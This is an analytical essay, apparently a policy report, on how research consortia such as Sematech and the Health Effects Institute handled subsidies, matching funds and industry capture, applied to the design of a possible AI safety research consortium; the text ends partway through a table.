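In the mid-1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese ones, partly because American factories wasted more silicon wafers. The National Academies describe comparisons in which American plants successfully processed 80 to 90 per cent of their wafers, against 98 per cent in Japan. In 1987 a Defense Department task force recommended a joint research effort by industry and government. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded Sematech that year.

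*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how Sematech worked. Its budget was about $200m a year, and the Defense Department matched members' contributions up to $100m. Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at the Austin plant, for between six and 30 months. Sematech did not design or sell chips, and it put no limits on what members did in their own laboratories. A member could therefore pay its dues and cut its own research by the same amount or more.

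Sematech originally planned to make chips at factory scale, starting with memory chips using 0.8-micron technology and beginning the move to 0.5 microns in 1990 (Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, 1989). It soon shifted to paying equipment makers to develop better machines. It spent less than $30m on this work in 1989 and about $130m of a $233m budget in 1991. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips and was handing out grants to equipment companies.

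The new programme probably suited rivals better. *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* (Majewski, 2004) found that direct competitors are more likely to pay outsiders to do their joint research, which keeps their own know-how out of it. Grants to equipment makers were also more likely to add research, because a chipmaker has little reason to pay alone to develop a machine that its competitors can buy. But about 80 per cent of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years (*Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*), and companies often fund that kind of work without help.

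In July 1994 Sematech's board voted to stop taking federal money, and the consortium received its last $50m in fiscal 1996. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an implicit 1987 agreement that the subsidy would end after ten years if the consortium succeeded. In its final report to the Defense Department, Sematech (1997) put the government's total contribution at $848m and the members' at $863m.

Sematech called the results a resounding success. American chipmakers had overtaken their Japanese rivals in world market share in 1992, and the government had collected more than $34.7bn in tax from Sematech's members. The tax figure is almost no evidence of what the subsidy achieved, since IBM and Hewlett-Packard would have paid tax without it. Irwin and Klenow list other likely causes of the recovery in market share: a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan, and a shift in demand from memory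 chips to microprocessors. Sematech's report quotes praise from the GAO, Congress's auditor, but omits the warning in GAO's *Federal Research* that it was uncertain whether anyone could repeat the success.

### What happened to members' own research

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about what Sematech did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, the consortium gets companies to pay for research that each would rather leave to its rivals, so research spending rises by at most the 1 per cent of sales that members pay in dues. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members replace several versions of the same project with one, so they spend less but learn just as much.

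They collected the accounts of 71 American companies for the years 1970 to 1993. The sample covered companies whose main business was semiconductors, so it included only six of Sematech's 14 members and left out IBM, AT&T and other large companies that made chips alongside many other products.

| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Sematech members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
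| Other companies | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' research spending rose, but much less than non-members'. Membership may not explain the gap, because companies that entered the industry in the 1980s may have done more research than the ones they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own earlier record, and allowed for its age, its research in the previous year and the state of the industry. They estimated that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. The margins of error are wide. One of their main estimates, a fall of 1.3 points, is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 points.

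The dollar estimate assumes that membership in Sematech lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.4 percentage points. In 1991 the members in the sample had sales of $20.7bn and spent $2.2bn on research, including their dues. On this estimate, they would have spent about $2.5bn without Sematech, so the consortium reduced their research spending by about $300m a year.

A third possibility is that members let the government pay for work they were already doing. In that case their spending should have fallen by no more than the subsidy, which was at most $100m a year. The estimated fall, $300m, is three times as large and covers only six members. Sharing explains a fall of that size more easily, because one joint project can let several companies each drop their own, though part of the $300m could still be public money replacing private money. Part of the estimated fall could also reflect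 higher sales rather than lower research spending. If Sematech helped its members sell more chips, their research would have shrunk as a share of sales without any cut.

Sharing benefits the companies, but it is a poor argument for a subsidy. It resembles the $12m project in the earlier example, which three developers could profitably split without public money. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members how Sematech had affected their research budgets. Only five answered, and none reported an increase. Three said they had paid their dues out of an unchanged budget, and two said Sematech had let them spend less.

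### A second look at the same companies

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data but couldn't reproduce many of the results. The published table had swapped two sets of estimates, and one fall printed as 1.04 points should have been about 0.01. A calculation weighted by company assets still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. The sample of 71 companies also included 12 that weren't directly involved in making semiconductors and 11 that made only simple components such as single transistors.

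When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, the estimates became less precise. They concluded that, to the extent the estimates could be trusted, Sematech seemed to have reduced its members' research somewhat. The $300m is therefore best read as a rough estimate from one version of the calculation.

They objected more strongly to what Irwin and Klenow had inferred from it, because sharing doesn't have to reduce research. Suppose two chipmakers each need $30m of groundwork before they can spend $20m on a product that would earn $40m. Alone, each would spend $50m to earn $40m, so neither starts. If they share the groundwork, each pays $15m for it and $20m for its own product, and makes $5m. Sharing therefore raises total research spending from nothing to $70m.

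The same could happen in AI safety. A shared method for finding out what happens inside a model might make it worthwhile for each developer to study its own models when it otherwise wouldn't, so the consortium's work would lead to more private research. But a shared test for dangerous biological knowledge would be more likely to replace tests that developers already run.

In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, Link, Teece and Finan (1996) calculated what Sematech's members had gained from a sample of completed projects. They concluded that Sematech had advanced important technologies that companies couldn't have justified paying for outside a collaboration. Some of this was probably additional research. But the comparison is with companies working alone, so it doesn't show that they needed public money to work together. As Flamm and Wang point out, the study also didn't measure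 how members changed their own research budgets. Members could have cut research elsewhere while Sematech started projects that no company would have funded.

Gains to companies that hadn't paid would be better evidence for a subsidy. Flamm and Wang summarise John Horrigan's study of how share prices reacted to Sematech's technical announcements. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, gained the most. Non-members seemed to gain a little too, which suggests that some of the benefit spilled over.

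Supporters of Sematech usually cite gains to members instead. *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, an opinion article by Kevin Frazier in The Fulcrum, calls for a "SEMATECH for AI" to fund basic research and model evaluations. It reports that Intel saved $300m from a cumulative investment of $17m. According to Irwin and Klenow, Intel estimated its savings at $200m to $300m and paid $17m each year, so its return was several times lower than the article's figures imply. The return was still very high, which weakens the case for a subsidy, because a company with so much to gain had a strong reason to pay for the work itself.

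### Japan's consortia

Japan's government sponsored at least 237 research consortia between 1959 and 1992, with 1,171 companies taking part, according to Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*. One was the chip project that brought Fujitsu and its rivals together. Consortia were partly a way to get public money. After the government set up a formal scheme for them in 1961, it gave much less to individual companies, and a company that wanted a large research subsidy had to join a consortium.

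Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that frequently took part spent more on research as a result, and their research became more productive. They allowed for the possibility that the most productive companies were the keenest to join. In an earlier version under the same title, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) traced part of the effect to knowledge that passed between members. Irwin and Klenow found the opposite effect on research spending at Sematech.

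Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, used patents to find out which consortia worked best. They had usable data on about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. With help from the Japanese Patent Office, they matched each consortium's technical goals to patent categories, then counted its members' patents in those categories before, during and after the project. For most consortia, they could also compare the members with similar companies that hadn't joined. They counted American patents as a check on quality, since a Japanese company would bother to translate an application only for its more promising ideas.

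The study also controlled for each project's spending, since more money alone would normally produce more patents. Consortia did better when they concentrated on basic research and when their members had more to learn from one another. They tended to do worse when members competed to sell the same products, but the evidence for this was weaker. The finding on basic research rests on average ratings for only 53 consortia, and the patent categories included some inventions that were related to a project's goals but not part of them. Patents would be an even worse measure for AI safety, where much of the useful output is papers, tests and software.

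A distinction Sakakibara makes might explain why members of Japanese consortia spent more and Sematech's apparently spent less. Companies with similar abilities tend to form a consortium to share costs, while those with different abilities tend to do it to learn from one another. Companies that join to learn have reason to spend more, because they need research of their own to use what they learn. Sematech's members were all chipmakers. Japanese officials generally looked for companies with complementary strengths, and these companies often weren't direct rivals.

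A consortium of frontier developers would look more like Sematech. Its members hire similar people, build similar models and compete for the same customers, so they would join mainly to share costs. The government should therefore expect them to cut some of their own research. It could probably add more research by bringing in companies with other skills, such as chip designers and security firms, and by funding basic research.

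Japan also had special reasons to use consortia. Sakakibara notes that researchers seldom moved between large Japanese companies and that universities had weak links with industry, so a consortium was one of the few ways for companies to exchange knowledge. AI researchers change employers often and have close ties to universities, so a consortium would add less to what they already learn from one another.

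### The sums for an AI consortium

Suppose the frontier developers together spend $100m a year on safety research. A government offers a consortium $50m, and the developers match it, then cut $60m from their own programmes. The table compares an all-cash match with one that includes computing credits, which the developers value at $30m but can supply for $10m.

| $m a year | Before | Match in cash | Match partly in credits |
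|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own programmes | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Developers' match, at cost | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Public money | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total research** | **100** | **140** | **120** |
| Developers' total cost | 100 | 90 | 70 |

With a cash match, $50m of public money raises research spending by $40m, or 80 cents for each public dollar. The developers can truthfully announce $50m for the consortium, although they are spending $10m less on safety than before. They have cut their other safety spending by $60m, of which $50m pays for the match and $10m is private money that the subsidy has replaced.

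If the developers match the subsidy with credits, research rises by only $20m, or 40 cents for each public dollar, and they save $30m a year. To cancel out the subsidy, they would need to cut $80m from their own programmes if they matched it with credits, or $100m if they matched it in cash.

Sematech's history suggests that the cash column can understate how much research a subsidy adds, because some of the work that developers cut may have been duplicated. Suppose the $60m they cut had paid for three versions of the same test, at $20m each. A consortium with $100m could run the test once for $20m and spend the other $80m on new work. If the $60m had paid for three different projects, the consortium would need $60m to replace them and would have $40m left. The accounts would be the same in both cases, but the first would produce twice as much new research. To tell the cases apart, a government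 would have to know which projects the developers had dropped, and whether the three tests were duplicates or useful checks on one another.

### What a computing credit is worth

A credit's cost to the developer can be very different from its value to researchers. If a university team receives $30m of credits and would have bought that much model use at the normal price, it gains the full $30m, whatever the credits cost the developer. If the team would have bought only $15m of model use with a cash grant, the remaining credits are worth less to it than their price. Credits for an unreleased model could be worth more than their stated value, because the team can't buy access to that model at any price.

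The cost to the donor also depends on demand for its chips. A credit costs little more than the electricity if the chips would otherwise be idle, but it costs the developer a sale if it is already turning customers away. Gan reports that Anthropic has warned it could end up with infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. A developer in that position could be generous with credits at the time they cost it least.

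A government could record two values for donated credits. It would count them toward the match at their audited cost to the donor, and use what researchers say they would have paid for them when choosing between projects. The figure of up to £300m for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab combines cash and credits, so it shows neither value. A simpler rule would require most of the match in cash. Sematech set its dues as a percentage of sales, so members couldn't meet them by overvaluing spare resources.

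### Holding developers to what they already spend

Another way to prevent cuts is to pay the subsidy only if developers keep up their own safety spending. American education law has similar "maintenance of effort" rules to stop states from replacing their own school funding with federal money. In the cash example, the developers would have to keep spending $100m on their own programmes and pay the $50m match on top. Total research spending would reach $200m instead of $140m, if they still joined on those terms.

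The baseline is hard to set for an industry that grows so fast. If the developers had planned to raise their safety spending from $100m to $150m next year, they could hold it at $100m, satisfy the rule and still have the consortium pay for $50m of work they would have done anyway. Setting the baseline as a share of each developer's research budget would help. The government would also need to use figures from before it announced the scheme, or developers might hold their spending down to get a lower baseline.

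A strict rule would also forbid useful savings. Developers that replaced three identical tests with one would break it, even if they lost nothing of value. A looser rule could let them cut duplicated work as long as they spent the savings on other safety research.

Sematech had no such rule. Federal law limited public money to half the cost of its research, and an outside auditor certified every year that the consortium had spent the money as Congress intended. The auditor checked the consortium's books, which couldn't show whether Intel or Motorola had cut research in its own laboratories.

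To enforce the rule for AI, auditors would have to examine each developer's accounts and decide what counts as safety research, though much of it also improves the product. Computing records aren't enough to decide this. According to Gan, a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but telling safety research from capabilities work is harder, and legitimate safety research can advance capabilities too.

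In its best-known promise, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, as Gan recounts. To check this, an auditor would need to know how much computing OpenAI had secured by that date, how much its researchers later used, and which of their projects counted. The pledge did not cover computing that the company acquired afterwards, so OpenAI could fulfil the pledge while safety's share of its total computing fell.

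Some spending is easier to verify, such as grants to universities or the salaries of a named safety team. But if the rule covered only those items, developers could protect them and cut other safety spending. The government could instead judge project by project whether its money would add research. Each developer would submit a confidential list of planned safety research before the consortium opened, and public money would fund only projects on none of the lists. Developers would have some reason to leave planned projects off, so officials would need enough technical knowledge to notice when an obvious one was missing.

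The government also couldn't count on economists to work out later whether the subsidy had added research. Irwin and Klenow had 65 non-members to compare with Sematech's members, and their finding still was not fully upheld when re-examined. If every frontier developer joined an AI consortium, there would be no comparison group. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, attribute the shortage of detailed studies partly to consortium managers and members, who thought that evaluation would lack rigour and take too much effort. A government should therefore ask for developers' spending records before it makes the first payment, while developers still have a reason to provide them.

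## Who decides what is studied and what is published?

Companies can steer a programme towards their own interests even when the subsidy leads to more research. This capture takes three forms. Companies can capture the questions by keeping a subject off the list of projects. They can capture the findings by influencing how researchers design, interpret or publish a study. They can also capture the rules, when regulators rely on evidence or advice that the industry has shaped.

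Companies can bring about each form through seats on boards, through control of data and models, and through researchers' hope of future grants. In an AI consortium it might look like this:

| | Seats on boards | Control of data and models | Hope of future grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | Members vote down a study of whether new models are ready for release | Nobody proposes a study of a model they won't be allowed to use | Universities propose what they think members will like |
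| **Findings** | Members delay a report, or ask for a different test | A developer gives testers too little time with the model | A researcher describes a bad result mildly |
| **Rules** | Members design the test that a regulator later adopts | The regulator has only the developers' own figures | The regulator's advisers also want industry grants |

A safeguard against one form of developer influence may not prevent another. A promise to publish every result does not help if nobody studies the questions that are awkward for developers. Even if an independent panel chooses the right questions, a developer can refuse access to the model needed to study them.

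### Sound research on safer subjects

American cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, soon after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice. They renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. It had no public partner. A board of outside scientists chose most of the grants, and grant recipients could generally publish what they found.

Those are real protections, but the Council spent much of its money on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, and little on the health effects of smoking. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed its grant-holders for *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe About the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991). Most believed that smoking caused serious disease, but few said their Council-funded research was about the link between tobacco and health.

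The companies could then point to respectable research as a sign that they took the problem seriously and that the science was unsettled. Their lawyers also selected "special projects", which bypassed the scientific board. In 1998 the companies agreed to close the Council as part of their settlements with American states. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades and that the Council had been part of the scheme.

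Unlike the tobacco companies, several AI developers warn the public about their own products. But a consortium could still make the same choice of subjects for innocent reasons. It could fund excellent work on how neural networks learn and let the researchers publish all of it, yet never test a member's newest model.

The European Union tried to prevent this kind of drift by giving the European Commission half the votes on the governing board of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a joint undertaking that began in 2008. EFPIA, the drug industry's European association, had the other half. The initiative's budget was about €2bn, of which half was EU cash and half was in-kind contributions from large drug companies. The EU's half went to universities, small companies, patient groups and public bodies, not to the large companies.

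In practice, companies had the most influence at the start. Groups of them typically proposed a topic and said what they would contribute. Universities and small companies then competed to join them, and independent experts judged the applications. The experts therefore had a say in who did the research, but much less in what it was about. Since a project needed companies to contribute, a topic that no company wanted was unlikely to go ahead.

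Expert groups evaluated the initiative for the Commission several times. They credited it with persuading rival companies to work together and share data on a scale that had been rare before. But the group that reviewed the first phase in 2017 found it hard to show that patients had benefited from new medicines as a result.

*More Private Than Public*, a 2020 report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Health Advocates, argued that companies had used the initiative to pursue commercial priorities. Its main example was that the companies had turned down a Commission proposal, made before the Covid-19 pandemic, for work on preparing for epidemics.

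The initiative's defenders reply that it spent heavily on infectious disease, including a large Ebola programme and research on antibiotic resistance. Drug companies expect to earn little from either, so the charge that they funded only profitable work is too strong. The rejected proposal is still a serious problem for supporters of AI consortia, because the public side couldn't get the topic started even with half the votes and half the money. A government could avoid that by reserving part of its contribution for subjects that no member has agreed to support.

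### A trial planned with its sponsors

In the United States, alcohol companies helped shape the design of a government-sponsored trial. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted to know whether moderate drinking protects people from heart disease. According to MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies*, some of the 7,800 participants were to have one drink a day and the others none, and researchers would count new cases of heart disease and diabetes in each group.

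The ten-year MACH15 trial was to cost about $100m. NIAAA expected to pay $20m, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018) put private donations at $67.7m, from funders including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. The money came through the Foundation for the NIH, a non-profit that collects industry donations and passes them on, to keep donors from influencing the research. The title page of the trial's protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Mukamal, 2018), listed only NIAAA as the funder.

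The donors had influenced the research before the foundation was involved. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) is based on e-mails that officials, researchers and executives sent between 2013 and 2015. The trial's researchers had approached Diageo in 2013, and an industry-funded body then collected other producers' comments on the trial's design.

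The companies discussed whether breast cancer should count as an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would present any negative results. One executive asked whether it was worth narrowing the age range. A researcher told the industry that one important finding "will be showing that moderate drinking is safe".

NIH suspended the trial in May 2018, after the New York Times reported on the meetings with the industry. In June, an NIH working group concluded that NIAAA staff had sought money from the companies improperly and had steered the funding to a lead investigator of their choice. The staff also seemed to have withheld information from the foundation and some of their colleagues.

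The working group also found that the trial had too few patients and too short a follow-up to measure the effect on cancer, and that its main measure of heart disease left out heart failure. The trial could therefore have shown the benefits of drinking while missing some of the harms.

Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency* reported that two NIH staff members had earlier thought the study too small to support significant conclusions. Peer reviewers had warned that industry input could bias it, and a senior NIAAA official had advised the researchers to ignore those comments.

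NIH cancelled the trial on 15 June 2018, after it had enrolled 105 people and spent $15.8m, including $4m of public money. The researchers stand by the integrity of their decisions. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2018) reports that a second internal inquiry found that a few NIAAA employees had broken the rules on soliciting gifts and bypassed the procedures for fair competition. Carome, of the campaign group Public Citizen, wanted an outside investigator because NIH had investigated itself.

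The public also lost a useful answer about how moderate drinking affects health. The National Academies later reviewed the evidence and reached no conclusion with high certainty. According to *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*, such certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial.

The case is a warning about matching rules in particular. Mitchell and colleagues point out that NIAAA officials thought the trial very unlikely to go ahead without the companies' money, so they had to persuade the companies that the trial would benefit them. If a government offers $50m for AI safety research on condition that developers match it, its officials will be under the same pressure. They may drop a study that developers dislike to save the rest of the programme, and nobody outside will know the study was considered.

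An independent intermediary can't undo promises that officials have already made. A government could instead publish a record of every meeting with developers from the day planning starts, and invite proposals only after it has set the research topics and the rules.

### How often company money goes with favourable results

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of many medical studies.

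Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (margin of error 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

The review had only four papers on harms to combine, and their results were too imprecise to show a difference between sponsored and other studies. An earlier edition, based on 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to detect harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

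The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, such as whether researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Their more favourable results probably come from choices those checks don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, measure the outcome most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. It may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

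Joint funding might reduce sponsors' influence on results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, against 80 per cent of those funded by industry and others. But the difference may arise because public funders joined trials whose outcomes were less certain. The study also covered only the most cited trials, and doctors tend to cite successes.

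Outside drug trials, the evidence is less consistent. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificial sweeteners and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. However, four reviews is a very small sample.

*Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) found no sign of a funding effect in research on alcohol and heart disease, except for stroke. Only the studies with possible industry funding suggested that alcohol protected against stroke. The pattern is clearer in review articles. According to *The emperor has no clothes*, every systematic review by authors with alcohol-industry connections reported benefits from light drinking, while other reviews were divided.

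Applying the figure of 1.27 to AI safety research would be a mistake. In a typical drug trial, one company pays to test its own product, and a good result helps to sell it. Much of the research an AI consortium would fund has no result that is good or bad for sales. For example, a new method for examining a model's internals may work or fail without making any member's product look better. Rival developers may also welcome bad results for each other's models.

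Sponsors could influence results more in tests of consortium members' own models than they do in medicine. Researchers usually have to register a drug trial in advance and name the outcome they will measure, and American regulators often examine the underlying data. An AI developer can usually run several versions of a test and publish the one it prefers. Registering the test plan before researchers get access to the model would limit that freedom and cost very little.

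### The Health Effects Institute

American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have had a more successful arrangement since 1980, the Health Effects Institute (HEI). A 1977 law required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science", with each side distrusting the other's studies. The EPA and the companies therefore founded HEI to produce research that both would accept.

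HEI usually receives half its money from EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25m, so HEI probably received about $10m a year in total. Universities and other outside teams do most of its research.

Greenbaum, who was HEI's president, explains how it limits the sponsors' influence at each stage:

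1. The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
2. Sponsors and others give their views on a five-year research plan.
3. The board appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors. This committee picks the studies in open competition and oversees them.
4. The board appoints a separate review committee in the same way. It examines each study when it is finished, with access to the underlying data.
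5. HEI publishes every result, good or bad, with the review committee's commentary. Researchers can also publish in journals, but they have to give HEI a full report of every analysis they did.

Splitting the two committees matters because people who choose a study have a stake in its success. A research committee that had spent $1m on a project might be reluctant to call it a failure, and the review committee does not have that stake. The full report stops researchers from showing only the analyses that came out well. The committee members listed in the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) all worked at universities.

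HEI's best-known test was a dispute over two studies of air pollution. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of more than 550,000 adults found a 17 per cent difference between the most and least polluted of 50 cities.

In 1997 EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Critics in industry and Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the Cancer Society then asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to a team HEI would choose.

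The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how HEI's board then appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions at the start. Members of HEI's review committee, who had not supervised the work, examined the results at the end.

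Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It put the extra deaths at 28 per cent instead of 26 in the Six Cities Study, and at 18 per cent instead of 17 in the Cancer Society study. It found a few errors in the data, but correcting them made no material difference. It couldn't audit the Cancer Society's pollution measurements, so it built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same answer.

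The team then tried many other ways of analysing the data, adding factors such as physical activity, income and the number of hospital beds. Most made little difference, but the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and for the similarity of neighbouring cities. The link also seemed stronger among people who hadn't finished high school. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths.

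HEI thus confirmed the evidence for stricter rules while vehicle and engine makers paid half of its core budget. This is good evidence that a body funded by companies can publish findings they don't welcome. Nineteen of these companies were still sponsors in 2025.

HEI's example only partly applies to an AI consortium. The vehicle companies had a legal duty to test their emissions, so they would have had to pay for some research anyway. Frontier developers could leave a consortium that embarrassed them and have no further obligation. Anyone can measure outdoor air pollution, so HEI's researchers rarely need a carmaker's permission. The confidential data in the reanalysis belonged to the scientists under attack, who wanted somebody to vindicate them, whereas a developer with a damaging test result would have reason to withhold it.

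The reanalysis took two years, long enough for an AI model to go out of date. Its method could still help resolve disputes over tests that a developer can't publish in full for security reasons. A team chosen by neither the developer nor its critics could examine the records in confidence, repeat the test and report whether the original claim was right.

### From findings to rules

Regulators may not use good research well. HEI takes no position on policy because its board worried that people would read later findings as support for any position it had taken. This protects HEI's reputation but leaves others free to dispute what the findings mean.

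The fight over the Six Cities Study went on for decades. Opponents attacked it as "secret science" because the health records were confidential, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule that would have restricted its use of studies whose data weren't public. The rule could have excluded some of the strongest evidence on pollution without anyone having to show that it was wrong. A court threw out the final version in 2021.

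The choice of advisers matters too. E&E News' *Science adviser allowed oil group to edit research* reported that Tony Cox, who was overseeing an advisory committee's review of the particle standards, had let the American Petroleum Institute edit his work. Cox denied that the group had offered any meaningful edits. According to E&E News' *EPA advisers got oil funding for studies against car rule*, the same group had funded research by two other EPA advisers, and the carmakers' trade association used that research to argue for weaker fuel-economy rules. Several of the association's members were funding HEI at the time, so companies that support a neutral institute can still look elsewhere for evidence they prefer.

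*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that developers and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk from AI is acceptable. The paper draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found the study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

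Suppose a consortium finds that a safeguard blocks 99 out of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. In Starr's view, the consortium should report that number, and someone accountable to the public should decide whether one failure in a hundred is tolerable. In practice the two jobs are hard to separate, because whoever designs the test makes part of that decision by choosing what counts as a failure. The safeguard will look better if the test counts a failure only when the model gives complete instructions than if it also counts partial help.

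Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, and they don't measure how often regulators have adopted developers' limits. Governments also have some reason to listen to developers, who know the most about their models. But relying on developers becomes more dangerous when nobody else can check what they say, as would happen if the same companies funded the research, wrote the tests through a body like the planned Standards Authority, and held the only copies of the models.

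### Company money and AI research

Company money is already common in academic AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI professors whose funding could be traced had received support from large technology companies. Many researchers might therefore worry about losing a sponsor, but the study doesn't show that any of them changed a finding.

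The evidence is better on the choice of questions. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since the start of 2022. They found few or no papers on three subjects that they thought companies had little incentive to pursue: models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and systems designed to be safe from the outset. At least one of these gaps has since narrowed, because developers have published more on models trained to misbehave.

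*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared safety papers from five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. They paid less attention to problems that arise once people use a model, including errors in healthcare and finance and features that encourage addiction. Studying those problems could expose a company to lawsuits or lead it to remove something its customers like. But companies are also better placed to study models before release.

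The evidence on how companies control the publication of findings is mostly anecdotal. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look bad compared with OpenAI's. The company had reportedly also held back a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile to a rival. If so, supporters of a consortium can't rely on competitors to expose one another's failures. Companies that expect to keep working together may prefer to stay quiet about them.

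There doesn't yet seem to be an equivalent of the Cochrane review for AI safety, comparing the findings of company-funded and independent studies of the same models. A government that paid for both kinds could produce one quite cheaply by giving the same model and test to a team inside the consortium and a team outside it, and publishing the results together.

### Adapting HEI's rules to AI

An AI consortium could copy most of HEI's structure. Developers could comment on a research plan every year or two, since HEI's five-year interval is too long for AI. A committee without developers' staff would choose the studies, and another would review them. Existing AI funds don't guarantee this much independence. The Frontier Model Forum now runs the AI Safety Fund itself and hasn't said who makes the final selection. Even the government-run Alignment Project lets funders score applications by their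 own criteria.

HEI's rules would not ensure that researchers get access to developers' models. Developers should have to commit to providing access before the committee picks any studies, and the agreement should specify which models researchers can use, for how long and with how much computing power. Otherwise a member that argued against a study and lost could still prevent it by delaying access. The government could withhold some of the subsidy until the researchers confirm that they received what the developer promised.

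HEI's rule of publishing everything would also need an exception. A full account of how researchers defeated a safeguard against biological weapons could help others defeat it. But a developer could use the same argument to withhold a result that was merely embarrassing, so the review committee should decide what to withhold, with advice from government security experts. The committee could still report that the safeguard had failed and name the model, keeping only the method secret.

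## Does the research continue when public money ends?

The Health Effects Institute has lasted for decades, but many consortia end sooner. Governments usually promise money for a fixed term, often about five years, and a new government may cancel the programme before then. Members can leave if they change strategy or lose patience with the research. Funding from a surcharge runs out once customers find a way to avoid paying it.

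Sematech, which supporters of a subsidy can cite, carried on for almost two decades after its board gave up federal money. That was unusual compared with four other American programmes.

### Six members and a missing half

Suppose a consortium spends $60m a year on research. The government pays half, and six members pay $5m each. If the public money ends, the members must double their dues to $10m each or let the research shrink by half. If two of them then leave, the other four must pay $15m each to keep the programme at its original size.

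| $m a year | Public money | Dues per member | Total research | Share of budget lost if one more member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
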